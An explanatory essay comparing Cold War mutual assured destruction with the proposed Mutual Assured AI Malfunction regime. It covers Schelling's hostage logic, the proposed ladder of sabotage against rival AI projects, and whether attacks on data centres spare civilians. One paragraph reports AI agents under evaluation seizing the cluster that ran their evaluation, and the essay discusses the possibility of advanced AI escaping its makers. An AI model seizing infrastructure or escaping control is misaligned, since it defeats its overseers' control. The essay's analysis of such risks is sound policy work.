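# Mutual vulnerability in AI deterrence and in nuclear deterrence

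## What did it mean that cities were hostages under mutual assured destruction?

Mutual vulnerability is a condition in which each of two rivals can do the other grave harm and neither can prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this condition for much of the Cold War. Each came to have enough nuclear weapons, in enough silos and submarines, to destroy the other's society even after being attacked first. Strategists called this extreme form of mutual vulnerability mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Neither government could shield its own cities, so each relied on the other's fear of losing its cities in return to deter an attack. In the language of the time, each side's civilians were a hostage population, because their exposure to retaliation restrained their own government.

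In March 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, adapted the idea of mutual assured destruction to AI. They proposed that states dissuade one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening one another's AI projects, and they named the resulting regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). How well the borrowed name fits depends on the role that exposed cities played in nuclear deterrence.

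### The terms of nuclear strategy

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. A second strike is retaliation by whatever forces survive. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) explained the difference with two gunfighters in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. The revolver let either man kill the other but did not ensure that both would die, so each had a strong reason to draw first. If both could count on living long enough to shoot back with steady aim, neither would gain by hurrying. Schelling concluded that a balance of terror is stable only when neither side can destroy the other's ability to strike back. Strategists speak of crisis stability when nobody has a strong incentive to strike first even though war seems possible.

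Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, argued in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that a country does not deter anyone merely by owning nuclear weapons, because the weapons have to survive an attack. Many people at the time thought that nuclear weapons automatically brought stability. Wohlstetter associated this belief with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer's image of two scorpions in a bottle, and counted Winston Churchill among those who held it.

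Schelling gave an example in which the United States needs 100 missiles left after a Soviet attack to punish it adequately, and each Soviet missile has an even chance of destroying one American missile. If the Americans start with 200 missiles, the Soviets must fire a little over 200 to leave them with fewer than 100. If the Americans start with 400, the Soviets need more than 800, and if they start with 800, the Soviets need more than 2,400. A treaty that allowed both sides many missiles might therefore be safer than one that allowed them few. Schelling called this a greatly simplified view, and it was not a general argument for arms races. Hiding the weapons also protects them. He thought Americans might even hope that Soviet missile submarines would stay hard to find, because a government sure of its ability to retaliate has less reason to shoot early.

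Counterforce attacks target an opponent's weapons and the means of using them, while countervalue attacks target what the opponent values, above all its cities and industry. When the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, simulated nuclear attacks on Russia, its counterforce targets included missile silos, road-mobile missiles, submarine and bomber bases, warhead stores and command systems. It treated attacks on population centres separately, as countervalue scenarios.

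Planning against cities is much easier than planning against missiles. Leitenberg (2026) points out in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that large cities are few and do not move, so a planner can easily work out how many warheads it would take to destroy them. But an opponent can build more missiles, bury them or keep them moving. Accuracy also matters less against cities. A miss of two or three miles makes little difference when a multi-megaton bomb is aimed at a metropolis, but it may spare a missile under reinforced concrete.

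Deterrence by punishment threatens harm in return for an act, as when burglars face prison, while deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail, as walls and armed guards do. Schelling uses roughly this example in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), and notes that the American threat to destroy Soviet society was purely punishment and included no defence. A hundred million Soviet deaths would be "useless in stopping the Soviet attack", especially if they came after it.

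Deterrence by denial looked unpromising for cities. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling considered an air defence that had an even chance of saving Chicago from a large bomb, and found it discouraging. A defence that forced the enemy to triple the size of the attack might only persuade the enemy to triple it. The same defence could be well worth having around American missiles, because a good fraction of them would be enough to retaliate. Some strategists sought denial through offensive weapons instead. The political theorist Amadae cites Robert Jervis, who associated deterrence by denial with Wohlstetter, Colin Gray and Herman Kahn, and counted them among the advocates of plans for fighting with nuclear weapons.

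### Why the hostage has to stay alive

Schelling's account of the hostage depends on a distinction between brute force and what he called the power to hurt. Brute force can be used to take or hold something, or to disarm an opponent, regardless of what the opponent wants. Hurting people achieves nothing directly and is useful only when somebody changes course to avoid it. The victim must therefore know which conduct will bring on the pain and believe that complying will prevent it, because a person who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to comply. The two sides also need some room to bargain, since they would simply hurt each other if each took its greatest pleasure in the other's suffering.

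Schelling illustrates this with a story about Genghis Khan. Early in his career, the Khan killed defeated enemies on the theory that they could never be friends. Later he made captives, among them women, children and aged fathers, march ahead of his army, so that anyone who resisted would have to kill them first. The captives gave him a hold over people he had not yet fought, which killing his enemies had not done. "Hostages represent the power to hurt in its purest form," Schelling wrote. He read Hiroshima in a similar way, arguing that the bomb's political target was the survivors in Tokyo, who could still surrender and had more to lose.

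Under mutual assured destruction, each side's population served as a guarantee of its government's promise not to attack, which no court could enforce. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), a reprint of a 1960 essay, describes ancient despots who distrusted one another and so exchanged hostages, drank wine from the same glass and even swapped spies so that authentic information got through. Schelling called a stable balance of terror "a massive and modern version of an ancient institution". The difference was that neither side had to hand anyone over, because its missiles could reach the other side's women and children at home, thousands of miles away.

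Cities were useful as hostages only while they survived, which affected how a nuclear war might be fought. In a speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, proposed that even in a general nuclear war the main objective should be to destroy the enemy's military forces, not its civilians. He argued that this would give the enemy the strongest possible reason to spare American cities. Schelling defended the logic in a later chapter of *Arms and Influence*, abridged on the blog Isegoria as *We are dealing with a process that is inherently frantic* (2026). If the enemy's cities can be destroyed just as well tomorrow, he argued, destroying them all today throws away the main threat that might bring the enemy to terms. He found the same advice in Thucydides, where King Archidamus of Sparta urges the Spartans to treat Athenian land as a hostage and spare it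 for as long as possible.

Schelling insisted that shooting at missiles and sparing cities are separate ideas. A country shoots at missiles to destroy them before they are launched, and it spares cities "to keep them at our mercy". The two can conflict, because a large attack on Soviet forces would be noisy and confusing, and might push Soviet commanders to fire at American cities while they still could.

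A worse problem was that the proposal needed Soviet cooperation. Critics complained that the doctrine made sense only for the stronger power yet relied on restraint by the weaker one. The Soviet government publicly insisted that it would hit American and European cities whether it struck first or second. *Strategy and Resource Allocation*, an American analysis, explains why the Soviets would say this whether or not they meant it. Their forces were smaller, somewhat more vulnerable, and specialised in very large weapons that were far better at destroying cities than at destroying missiles. A government with such an arsenal would give up most of its leverage by agreeing to spare cities.

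Schelling reasoned from the hostage idea that a weapon that can kill only people, and cannot hit the other side's missiles, is defensive because its owner gains nothing by firing first, whereas an accurate weapon that can hit missile silos is provocative. He granted that perhaps nobody would want to exchange "quite that many hostages" for the sake of this one understanding. He also took seriously the objection that perfect safety for both arsenals would weaken American promises to allies, because a threat to begin mutual suicide over someone else's territory is hard to believe. He answered that limited reprisals might then become more believable, though he did not claim they would be safe.

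### How the Pentagon decided what was enough

During 1963 McNamara turned from avoiding cities to threatening their certain destruction. He had briefly considered "damage limitation", which meant avoiding cities and striking the Soviet forces that could do the most harm. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, explains in Arms Control Wonk's *Assured Destruction* (2011) why this approach failed. The more Soviet weapons the United States could destroy, the more the Soviet Union would probably build, so the target list had no natural limit. Many key targets were also presumably in or near cities. The chapter *Assured Destruction* in *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy* adds that damage limitation was making the deterrent message less clear.

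McNamara first defined the goal of assured destruction as the ability to absorb a Soviet first strike and then kill 25 to 30 percent of the Soviet population through immediate effects alone and destroy two-thirds of Soviet industry. He later lowered the figures to 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry.

These percentages reflected McNamara's judgment rather than a theory of Soviet psychology. The State Department's *Editorial Note*, part of the official history of American foreign policy, draws on a 1971 book by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in the Pentagon's Systems Analysis Office. They wrote that the President, Congress and apparently the public accepted this "judgment." Their office had calculated that retaliation with warheads equivalent to 100 megatons would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent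 of industry. With 200 megatons, the figures would rise to 21 and 72 percent. Beyond that, extra warheads would add little destruction for their cost.

So 100 megatons already met the industrial half of the later criterion, and the population half came within reach at about 200, where each added megaton was doing less additional damage. On the same population base, 20 to 25 percent is roughly 50 to 60 million people. The Pentagon seems to have settled on a level of destruction it could reach at a sensible price. The figure could still be useful for deterrence, since it is difficult to imagine a Soviet leader who would have tolerated 37 million deaths but not 50 million. But nobody had discovered the point at which deterrence begins.

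McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though the Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser at the time, later wrote that McNamara picked a number Congress would accept as large enough. Enthoven's office concluded that very many people would die on both sides whether the United States defended no cities against missiles, 25, or about 52. In the ABM Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave nearly all their cities undefended.

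### A condition and a policy

People use "MAD" to mean both a condition and a policy, and much of the argument about it shifts between the two meanings. As a condition, MAD means that either country could destroy the other's society after suffering a first strike. As a policy, it means that a government chooses to build forces capable of this, to threaten cities, or to accept that its own cities will remain exposed.

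American nuclear policy changed repeatedly. Sandia's *US Strategic Nuclear Policy* (2001), a history from one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, places massive retaliation under Eisenhower; flexible response, counterforce and assured destruction between 1961 and 1969; and "countervailing" strategy under Carter. A congressional hearing in the mid-1970s opened with the observation that the country had spent two years moving away from a "declared" policy of mutual assured destruction and towards limited nuclear options.

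The officers who would have had to fight the war seem never to have adopted mutual assured destruction as their doctrine. "I don't think Mutual Assured Destruction was ever a military-espoused doctrine," General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, told the magazine that published *In the Shadow of MAD*. He thought the military had a duty to prepare other, more flexible plans. American planners kept Soviet military targets on their lists throughout. Dougherty is not a neutral witness, because he had run the organisation with the most to lose from a minimal arsenal. But his account fits the way McNamara's Pentagon used assured destruction, which was mainly to judge how large a force to buy.

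Cities remained hostages through all these changes of plan. Schelling observed that if each side still had more than enough weapons to destroy the other after an exchange of counterforce strikes, the exchange would have been only a prelude. American cities stayed exposed whatever targets Washington chose, because Soviet missiles could reach them and nothing could reliably stop those missiles.

Deterrence under mutual assured destruction depended on who would be harmed and on whether the means of harming them would survive an attack. The harm had to fall on society as a whole, rather than on the retaliatory weapons, so that every leader stood to lose something no victory could make up for. The weapons also had to survive an attack. Otherwise the side that fired first could escape retaliation, and each side would again have a reason to fire first.

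The harm would also come after the forbidden act. Schelling wrote that if a jail is meant to keep criminals out of mischief by locking them up, more prisoners mean more success, but if it is meant to frighten people into obeying the law, the best jail is an empty one. Retaliation against cities could work only by frightening, because destroying Soviet cities after Soviet warheads had landed on American ones would not have saved any Americans.

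## What does AI deterrence threaten, and when would the threat be carried out?

Under MAIM, a state would carry out its threat before the event it fears. If it saw a rival closing in on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, it would sabotage the rival's AI project while the work was still going on. Unlike retaliation against cities, successful sabotage would be useful even if the threat had failed to deter the rival, because it would delay the rival's superintelligence.

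Proposals to use force against data centres are older than MAIM. *Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a 2023 TIME op-ed in which MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, with signatories willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, instead expected great powers to threaten one another's projects out of self-interest, with formal agreements perhaps following later.

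### Why states would fear a rival's superintelligence

A rival that built superintelligence could be dangerous whether or not it kept control of the system.

A state that kept control of superhuman AI might dominate everyone else. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists and engineers could field new weapons, such as advanced missile defences, faster than others could respond. They write that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. Good enough missile defences would also protect the owner's cities while leaving everyone else's exposed, which would end mutual assured destruction for the owner alone. AI deterrence is partly an attempt to prevent that.

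If the rival lost control, its own allies would be in danger too. The Hugging Face hack of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster of computers running their evaluation, is some evidence of how this might begin. In his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, says the hack followed almost the same arc as an attempted AI takeover, though the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over fully.

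A country's fear of domination depends on how far it lags behind its rival in AI. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that the gap would become large, because China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote and could probably steal American model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that a lead of a few months could grow enormously during an intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI systems do AI research and build their successors.

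Even a large lead in AI might not be enough for a country to dominate its rivals. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which collects arguments on each side, points out that a country can keep its nuclear command systems off any outside network, and that an AI-enabled attack on its arsenal would probably leave some warheads, potentially dozens. The country could still use those warheads to destroy the attacker's cities. Superintelligence would therefore have to defeat nuclear forces almost completely before its owner could act without fear of retaliation. This objection does not reduce the fear that a rival will lose control of its AI, because a threat to destroy cities cannot deter an AI system that does not care about them.

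### What the saboteur would attack

The target is the rival's AI programme: its data centres, chips, trained models, staff and know-how. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arranged the possible attacks on an escalation ladder:

- Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
- Covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil the training of a model so that it disappoints its makers. The authors compared this to Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment. They put the theft of model weights on the same rung.
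- Overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
- Physical strikes on data centres or power plants.
- Broader hostilities, meaning attacks on many data centres at once or threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Theft of a project's weights can be classed with sabotage, even though it leaves the project running. A defender of the proposal, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, explained that theft narrows the gap between the two states, which is also the saboteur's aim.

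*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that missile strikes are probably unnecessary. It recommends better means of cyberattack so that states would not have to resort to missiles, and it suggests building data centres far from cities in case a state did. It also recommends making each side's readiness to escalate common knowledge, so that neither would mistake a limited attack for the start of a war.

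Covert sabotage is poorly suited to that last aim. In Schelling's account, the victim has to know which conduct will bring on the pain. A laboratory that blames a disappointing model on bad luck learns nothing about its rival's resolve, so secret interference might delay one project without discouraging the next. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early, milder attacks could show a rival that it had crossed a line, but this works only if the rival notices them.

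The top rung of the ladder is a threat to a rival's assets outside AI. This is a threat of punishment, much like those the superpowers made in the Cold War, but the ladder does not specify which assets. Delaney's list of options includes frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers, tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics across the continental United States. He considers these far less likely than cyberattacks.

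### When the sabotage would come

A saboteur has to act on a forecast, whereas a government retaliating for a nuclear attack responds to something that has already happened. The sabotage has to come early enough to prevent superintelligence but late enough for the saboteur to have good evidence that the rival is building it.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main candidate for the trigger is an intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs engineers the next generation of AI on its own. They argue that disruption would clearly be justified if a rival state were running one. They say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene. David Abecassis, another critic they answer, thinks it could take only days or weeks. In that case, a state that waited for a recursion to begin would probably act too late. As a fallback,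 Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line earlier and relying on inspections to check compliance. This would leave more time to intervene, but the state would be sabotaging its rival on weaker evidence.

It is also not obvious when a recursion has begun, because the definition requires fully autonomous research and companies can hand over the work to AI a little at a time. Christiano expects much faster progress within the next year or two as AI starts to automate AI research. If he is right, governments may have to decide fairly soon how much automation is too much.

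The proposal's defenders have described the timing in different ways. The post that announced the proposal, *on the rationality of deterring asi*, says that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that states would probably threaten to sabotage projects pre-emptively. Strategists usually call an attack pre-emptive if it forestalls an imminent attack, and preventive if it removes a danger that may develop later. Sabotaging a recursion in its last months would be close to pre-emption. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also mention sabotaging an underground data centre during its construction, perhaps years before it could train anything, which looks more like prevention. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025), an outside scholar, describes the danger they have in mind as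 a window of opportunity for a "disarming preventive strike".

### A second vulnerability beside the nuclear one

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected MAIM to add a shared vulnerability, not to replace MAD. American, Russian and Chinese cities would remain exposed to nuclear weapons, and the three countries' AI projects would also be exposed to sabotage. The table compares the two vulnerabilities.

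| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What is exposed | Cities, their people and industry | The AI programme, and other assets if the conflict reaches the top of the ladder |
| Act that triggers the threat | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance, above all an intelligence recursion |
| Timing of the threatened harm | After the feared attack has begun | Before the rival has superintelligence |
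| What the victim loses | Its society | An AI project, or the time it takes to rebuild one |

The two vulnerabilities affect each other because any sabotage between these countries would be an attack by one nuclear power on another. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They conclude that China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and so might never carry out its threat of sabotage.

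Hendrycks and Khoja use nearly the same American threat to support their side. American generals have hinted at nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure without specifying how bad the attack would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja take this as proof that a vague threat can deter. But if the threat deters attacks on the power grid, it might also deter overt attacks on the power plants that supply American data centres. It would do less to deter covert sabotage, which may be why so much of the proposal concerns cyber operations.

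Like "MAD", "MAIM" can mean either a condition or a policy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claimed both that sabotage is already the default response to a bid for dominance and that governments should maintain this condition, for instance by agreeing not to harden their data centres. Wildeford and Delaney found it hard to tell which claim the paper was making, and criticised only the first.

Delaney later broke the prediction into premises, using the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China's sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months. If that also happens, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that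 all three happen.

Those are one analyst's guesses, and the premises are not fully separate, since Delaney admits that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the Americans to escalate. A threat that deterred perfectly would also never lead to sabotage, though Delaney says the United States might choose not to race, at least visibly, if it expected to be attacked and then to give way. Still, his exercise shows a difference from the nuclear case. Enthoven's office could calculate what 100 megatons would do to Soviet industry, but whether MAIM exists depends much more on what leaders in Beijing and Washington believe about a technology nobody has built.

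### Wildeford and Delaney's seven conditions

For the sake of argument, Wildeford and Delaney granted that superintelligence would bring world domination if nobody interfered. They then listed seven things that make MAD work and found that four are missing for AI and three are uncertain.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | Progress is gradual, so a state can creep forward | Missing |
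| Visibility | Governments can see missiles coming | A state might hide its project, and rivals might misjudge what they see | Missing |
| Attribution | The victim knows who fired | An AI attacker could imitate another country or have no clear operator | Missing |
| Ability to retaliate survives | Very likely | Nobody knows whether defences would hold against advanced AI | Uncertain |
| Retaliation succeeds | The enemy cannot intercept it | Sabotage might fail, or the owner might rebuild or move the work elsewhere | Uncertain |
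| Weapons stay under control | Warheads do not launch themselves | An advanced AI might escape its makers | Uncertain |
| Mutual understanding | Each side knows it would suffer a devastating reply | Governments do not yet think in these terms | Missing |

Wildeford and Delaney's comparison is not quite consistent about what corresponds to a nuclear attack in MAIM. It could be either the bid for superintelligence or the sabotage. In the row on attribution, they imagine AI systems attacking a country, but in the row on whether retaliation succeeds, they imagine a country attacking AI projects. The commenter who defended the proposal objected that MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, not attacks by AIs, but accepted that limited visibility and doubts about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than MAD.

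The row on control may even count in the proposal's favour. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state can safely store nuclear weapons for decades in the hope of never using them, but may not be able to do that with a powerful AI. But fear of an uncontrolled AI is one reason a rival would have for sabotage.

### The reply that MAIM is pre-emption

Hendrycks and Khoja responded that Wildeford and Delaney were judging MAIM by the standards of retaliation. Under MAIM, states would disrupt a project when they saw it as an imminent threat, without waiting to be attacked, so they don't need weapons or other means of retaliation that can survive a first strike. They compared this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They also said that MAIM does not need attribution, because a government that expects somebody to wreck its project has a reason to hold back even if it will never learn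 who did it.

This is a good answer on retaliation but a weaker one on attribution. The prospect of anonymous sabotage might well deter a government, but the proposal is also supposed to push states towards negotiation, and a victim that cannot identify the saboteur does not know whom to negotiate with.

The reply does not resolve Wildeford and Delaney's other doubts, and it makes some of them more serious. A saboteur needs to see the rival's project clearly, because by the time the danger is unmistakable it may be too late to act. Hendrycks and Khoja do address red lines, arguing that ambiguous ones can deter and that states can clarify them by talking. They also say sabotage is currently feasible because the best AI needs enormous, visible data centres and most laboratories have lax security.

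Mutual understanding is harder to establish. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), MAIM can work only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and there is always someone who hasn't heard of it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to adapt, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. There was little sign of such a change in September 2026. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* quotes Donald Trump's "Whoever wins AI wins" and describes Washington and Beijing as both hurtling forward. Leaders who feared sabotage would presumably be more hesitant.

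By calling MAIM pre-emption, Hendrycks and Khoja concede that it differs substantially from MAD. They now describe the parallel as "pedagogical" and say that their argument depends on the particular features of AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang relied on the parallel more in their earlier TIME op-ed, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which said that the pursuit of nuclear monopoly had given way to the stability of MAD and that AI might soon enter a parallel dynamic. According to Schelling, MAD was stable because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first. That can't explain the stability of a regime in which states plan to strike first, so MAIM's defenders need another explanation.

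The Iranian comparison gives Hendrycks and Khoja little support. The United States could attack Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran could not do the same to the American one. The case therefore shows that pre-emption is possible, but not that it can be mutual. If American pre-emption was still "ongoing" in September 2025, as they put it, the threat of it had not persuaded Iran to stop.

They also set a lower standard of success for MAIM. MAD has helped prevent nuclear war for decades, while they hope MAIM will hold off destabilising AI projects for "some years", until states can move to a regime with better verification. *Against racing to AGI* also treats any such regime as temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will probably undermine it, whether or not states have agreed on a replacement.

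## Does AI deterrence target only a rival's strategic assets and spare its people?

Sabotaging a data centre is in some ways like attacking a missile silo. Both attacks target the source of a feared power, and neither has to kill the rival's civilians to succeed. AI deterrence can therefore look like a counterforce posture, one that keeps nuclear strategy's targeting of weapons but drops its threat to populations.

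Whether an attack counts as counterforce depends on what the attacker aims at, whether the attack is meant to disarm the rival or to hurt it, and who suffers. These criteria can give different answers. A nuclear strike on a missile base beside a town, for example, would be counterforce in its aim but would still kill townspeople.

### What the saboteur aims at

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear superintelligence largely because its owner could use it to develop decisive weapons. Data centres would train and run the system, so destroying them would remove the danger, much as destroying a silo removes a missile. This would not require attacking civilian targets such as banks or housing estates.

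Some American military thinkers already describe data centres as strategic assets. In an op-ed summarised by Fortune (2026), David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and now dean of the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, argued that data infrastructure will be key to connecting the Pentagon's long-range munitions, combat aircraft, missile defences and drones. He was defending data centres against Americans who object to them, but his argument also gives an enemy a reason to attack them.

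However, a data centre training a model is more like a weapons factory than a missile silo, because a half-trained model is neither a weapon nor a means of using one. Nuclear planners treated factories and silos differently. McNamara's criterion for assured destruction included the loss of half of Soviet industry, because he counted industry among the things Soviet leaders would hate to lose.

Even a finished system might not be a weapon. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The report concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance on a wide variety of tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant. The owner would have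 to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and this might sometimes fail.

Stokes describes five ways in which AGI could affect the balance of power between the United States and China:

- faster economic growth
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale loss of control over the AI
- political effects that follow from the rest

Only the third is straightforwardly military. If a government sabotages a rival's AGI mainly because it fears the rival will grow rich, it is attacking the rival's future economy, which is closer to countervalue than to counterforce. The counterforce label is much more convincing when the government fears a missile defence that would end mutual assured destruction. But the same general-purpose system might produce both the growth and the missile defence, and a saboteur could not then stop the missile defence without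 also stopping the growth.

### Whether the attack disarms or hurts

Schelling's distinction between brute force and the power to hurt gives a way to sort the attacks. Sabotage counts as brute force if the saboteur would want to carry it out even when the rival's leaders would never learn of it or would not mind the loss. Otherwise, it relies on the power to hurt.

Quietly sabotaging a training run sets a rival's AI project back even if nobody notices. So does a cyberattack or missile strike that disables the data centre doing the training. The attacker may also hope to frighten the rival into giving up, but the attack is useful without that. In this sense, most steps on the escalation ladder are ways to disarm the rival.

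The top rung is different because attacking assets that have nothing to do with AI would not delay superintelligence. It could help only if the rival's government changed course to avoid further attacks, so it is a threat to hurt the rival rather than disarm it. Attacks on many data centres at once are harder to classify. They would disarm the rival if it could otherwise move the project between sites, but would mainly hurt it if most of the sites had never been suitable for the project.

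Stealing a rival's model weights takes away only its lead, so the theft neither disarms the rival nor hurts it in the usual sense. Nuclear deterrence has no good equivalent, since copying the plans of an enemy's missile does not reduce the danger that the enemy will fire it.

### Who would be harmed

Data centres, unlike missile silos, usually serve civilians too. Banks, hospitals, shops and government offices rent computing power in them, and AI companies can use the same chips to train a new model and to answer customers' questions. The harm to bystanders depends a lot on the method of attack. Spoiling one training run might leave every customer unaffected, whereas a missile would destroy their services along with the model. Cyberattacks fall in between, because an attacker may not be able to contain them. Stuxnet, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang offer as a comparison for covert sabotage,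 reached many computers outside Iran but did them little harm.

The mixture of uses may be especially awkward for an American saboteur. According to CNAS, AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and might never do so. If Chinese companies focus more on useful, less ambitious systems, an attack on a Chinese data centre is more likely to interrupt ordinary business and less likely to stop a bid for dominance.

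The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times responded to Stokes with an angry editorial, *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, which calls talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". That is overstated for data centres in general, since governments on both sides want AI for their armed forces, and the laws of war do not protect every object with civilian users from attack. The editorial argues more convincingly that if a country may label another's supercomputers a strategic threat, it can do the same to chip plants, power grids and communications hubs.

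The ladder already extends to some of these, since it includes attacks on the power plants that supply data centres. Delaney likewise describes the threat as covering energy infrastructure. If a plant feeds only one data centre, its loss need not affect anybody else. But a large plant on the public grid also supplies homes, hospitals and water pumps, and a long blackout can kill people. An AI programme also includes its researchers, who are mostly civilians, so a state that assassinated them would be both targeting a strategic asset and killing people.

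*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American technology companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026. That is roughly 2.5 percent of American annual output, although some of the spending goes abroad. Losing a large part of this investment would hurt many people outside the AI laboratories, because many Americans hold shares in these companies through their pensions. The loss would still be much smaller than the half of Soviet industry in McNamara's criterion, and no single act of sabotage would destroy a whole year's investment.

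The difference in deaths is larger still. Assured destruction would have killed tens of millions of people, whereas a conventional strike on an isolated data centre might kill only the people on shift. Even a strike that blacked out a region in winter would probably kill far fewer people than one large nuclear weapon on a city. So AI deterrence does spare people compared with mutual assured destruction, provided the conflict does not escalate to nuclear war.

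### City avoidance for data centres

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to reduce deaths further by building data centres far from cities, and compare this to "city avoidance", the idea behind McNamara's Ann Arbor speech. The analogy is loose because McNamara wanted the attacker to avoid cities, whereas under MAIM the owner of the data centre would do so, by building it away from its own people before any conflict began.

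The purposes also differ. Schelling wanted to spare cities partly because a living city could still serve as a hostage. Remote data centres reduce the number of bystanders in a limited strike, and perhaps the pressure on the victim's government to escalate, but they have no such use in bargaining.

Many data centres in the United States are close to homes and government headquarters, which would make it hard to confine an attack to strategic assets. Natalie Balents, who writes on technology policy, gives the example of "Data Center Alley", three counties in northern Virginia with more than 300 facilities that carry an estimated 70 percent of global internet traffic. They are a short drive from the Pentagon and CIA headquarters. She warns that adversaries who strike data centres abroad might apply the same logic there. A missile aimed at a Virginian data centre would land in the suburbs of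 Washington, and the American government might reasonably wonder whether the real target was its military command.

The heavy traffic these buildings carry also suggests that they largely serve the ordinary internet, so someone trying to stop one superintelligence project would have little reason to attack most of them. Whether an attack could avoid cities depends on where the largest training runs take place. Those can be further from cities, because training doesn't require quick responses to users.

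China has been moving computing away from its most crowded provinces to save on energy and cooling, which also achieves some of what MAIM recommends. The Washington Examiner's *Energy, infrastructure, and America’s hidden arms race with China* (2026) explains that the Eastern Data and Western Compute initiative of 2022 encouraged companies to build in the west, where energy is abundant and cooler weather makes it cheaper to cool the machines. Most of China's people, and so most of its AI users, live in the east.

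This coincidence may not last. A government that expected missile strikes might put its data centres in suburbs rather than in the desert, because an attacker would hesitate to bomb them there. Combatants in other wars have had the same incentive to hide behind civilians. If governments did this, city avoidance would depend on the restraint of the side being threatened, much as McNamara's version depended on Soviet restraint.

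### Stokes's cyber and kinetic options

Stokes's report describes the sabotage of AI from the point of view of a possible saboteur. Stokes declines to judge whether AGI will emerge, but supposes that it is imminent or already exists in order to think through the consequences. Some press accounts made the report sound more bellicose than it is. Wilkins (2026), for example, wrote in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that the report assumes AGI is inevitable.

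His recommendations are more cautious than the headlines, but not all of them are peaceful. He recommends that American policymakers rehearse a crisis in which China is developing AGI, to find out when and how they might intervene. He also wants them to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. His other recommendations are diplomatic channels with China and a technically sophisticated way to track progress towards AGI.

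Stokes considers how a "laggard state" might intervene against a "leading state". The laggard could sabotage the leader's AGI systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and Wilkins quotes his view that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news article on the report, this is because states already accept cyberattacks to some degree as normal behaviour below the threshold of war.

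Stokes's final option is to attack data centres with missiles and bombs. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him calling this option "the most dangerous", with the greatest risk of escalation. He says conventional munitions can destroy data centres, but that bombing them would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed with each other.

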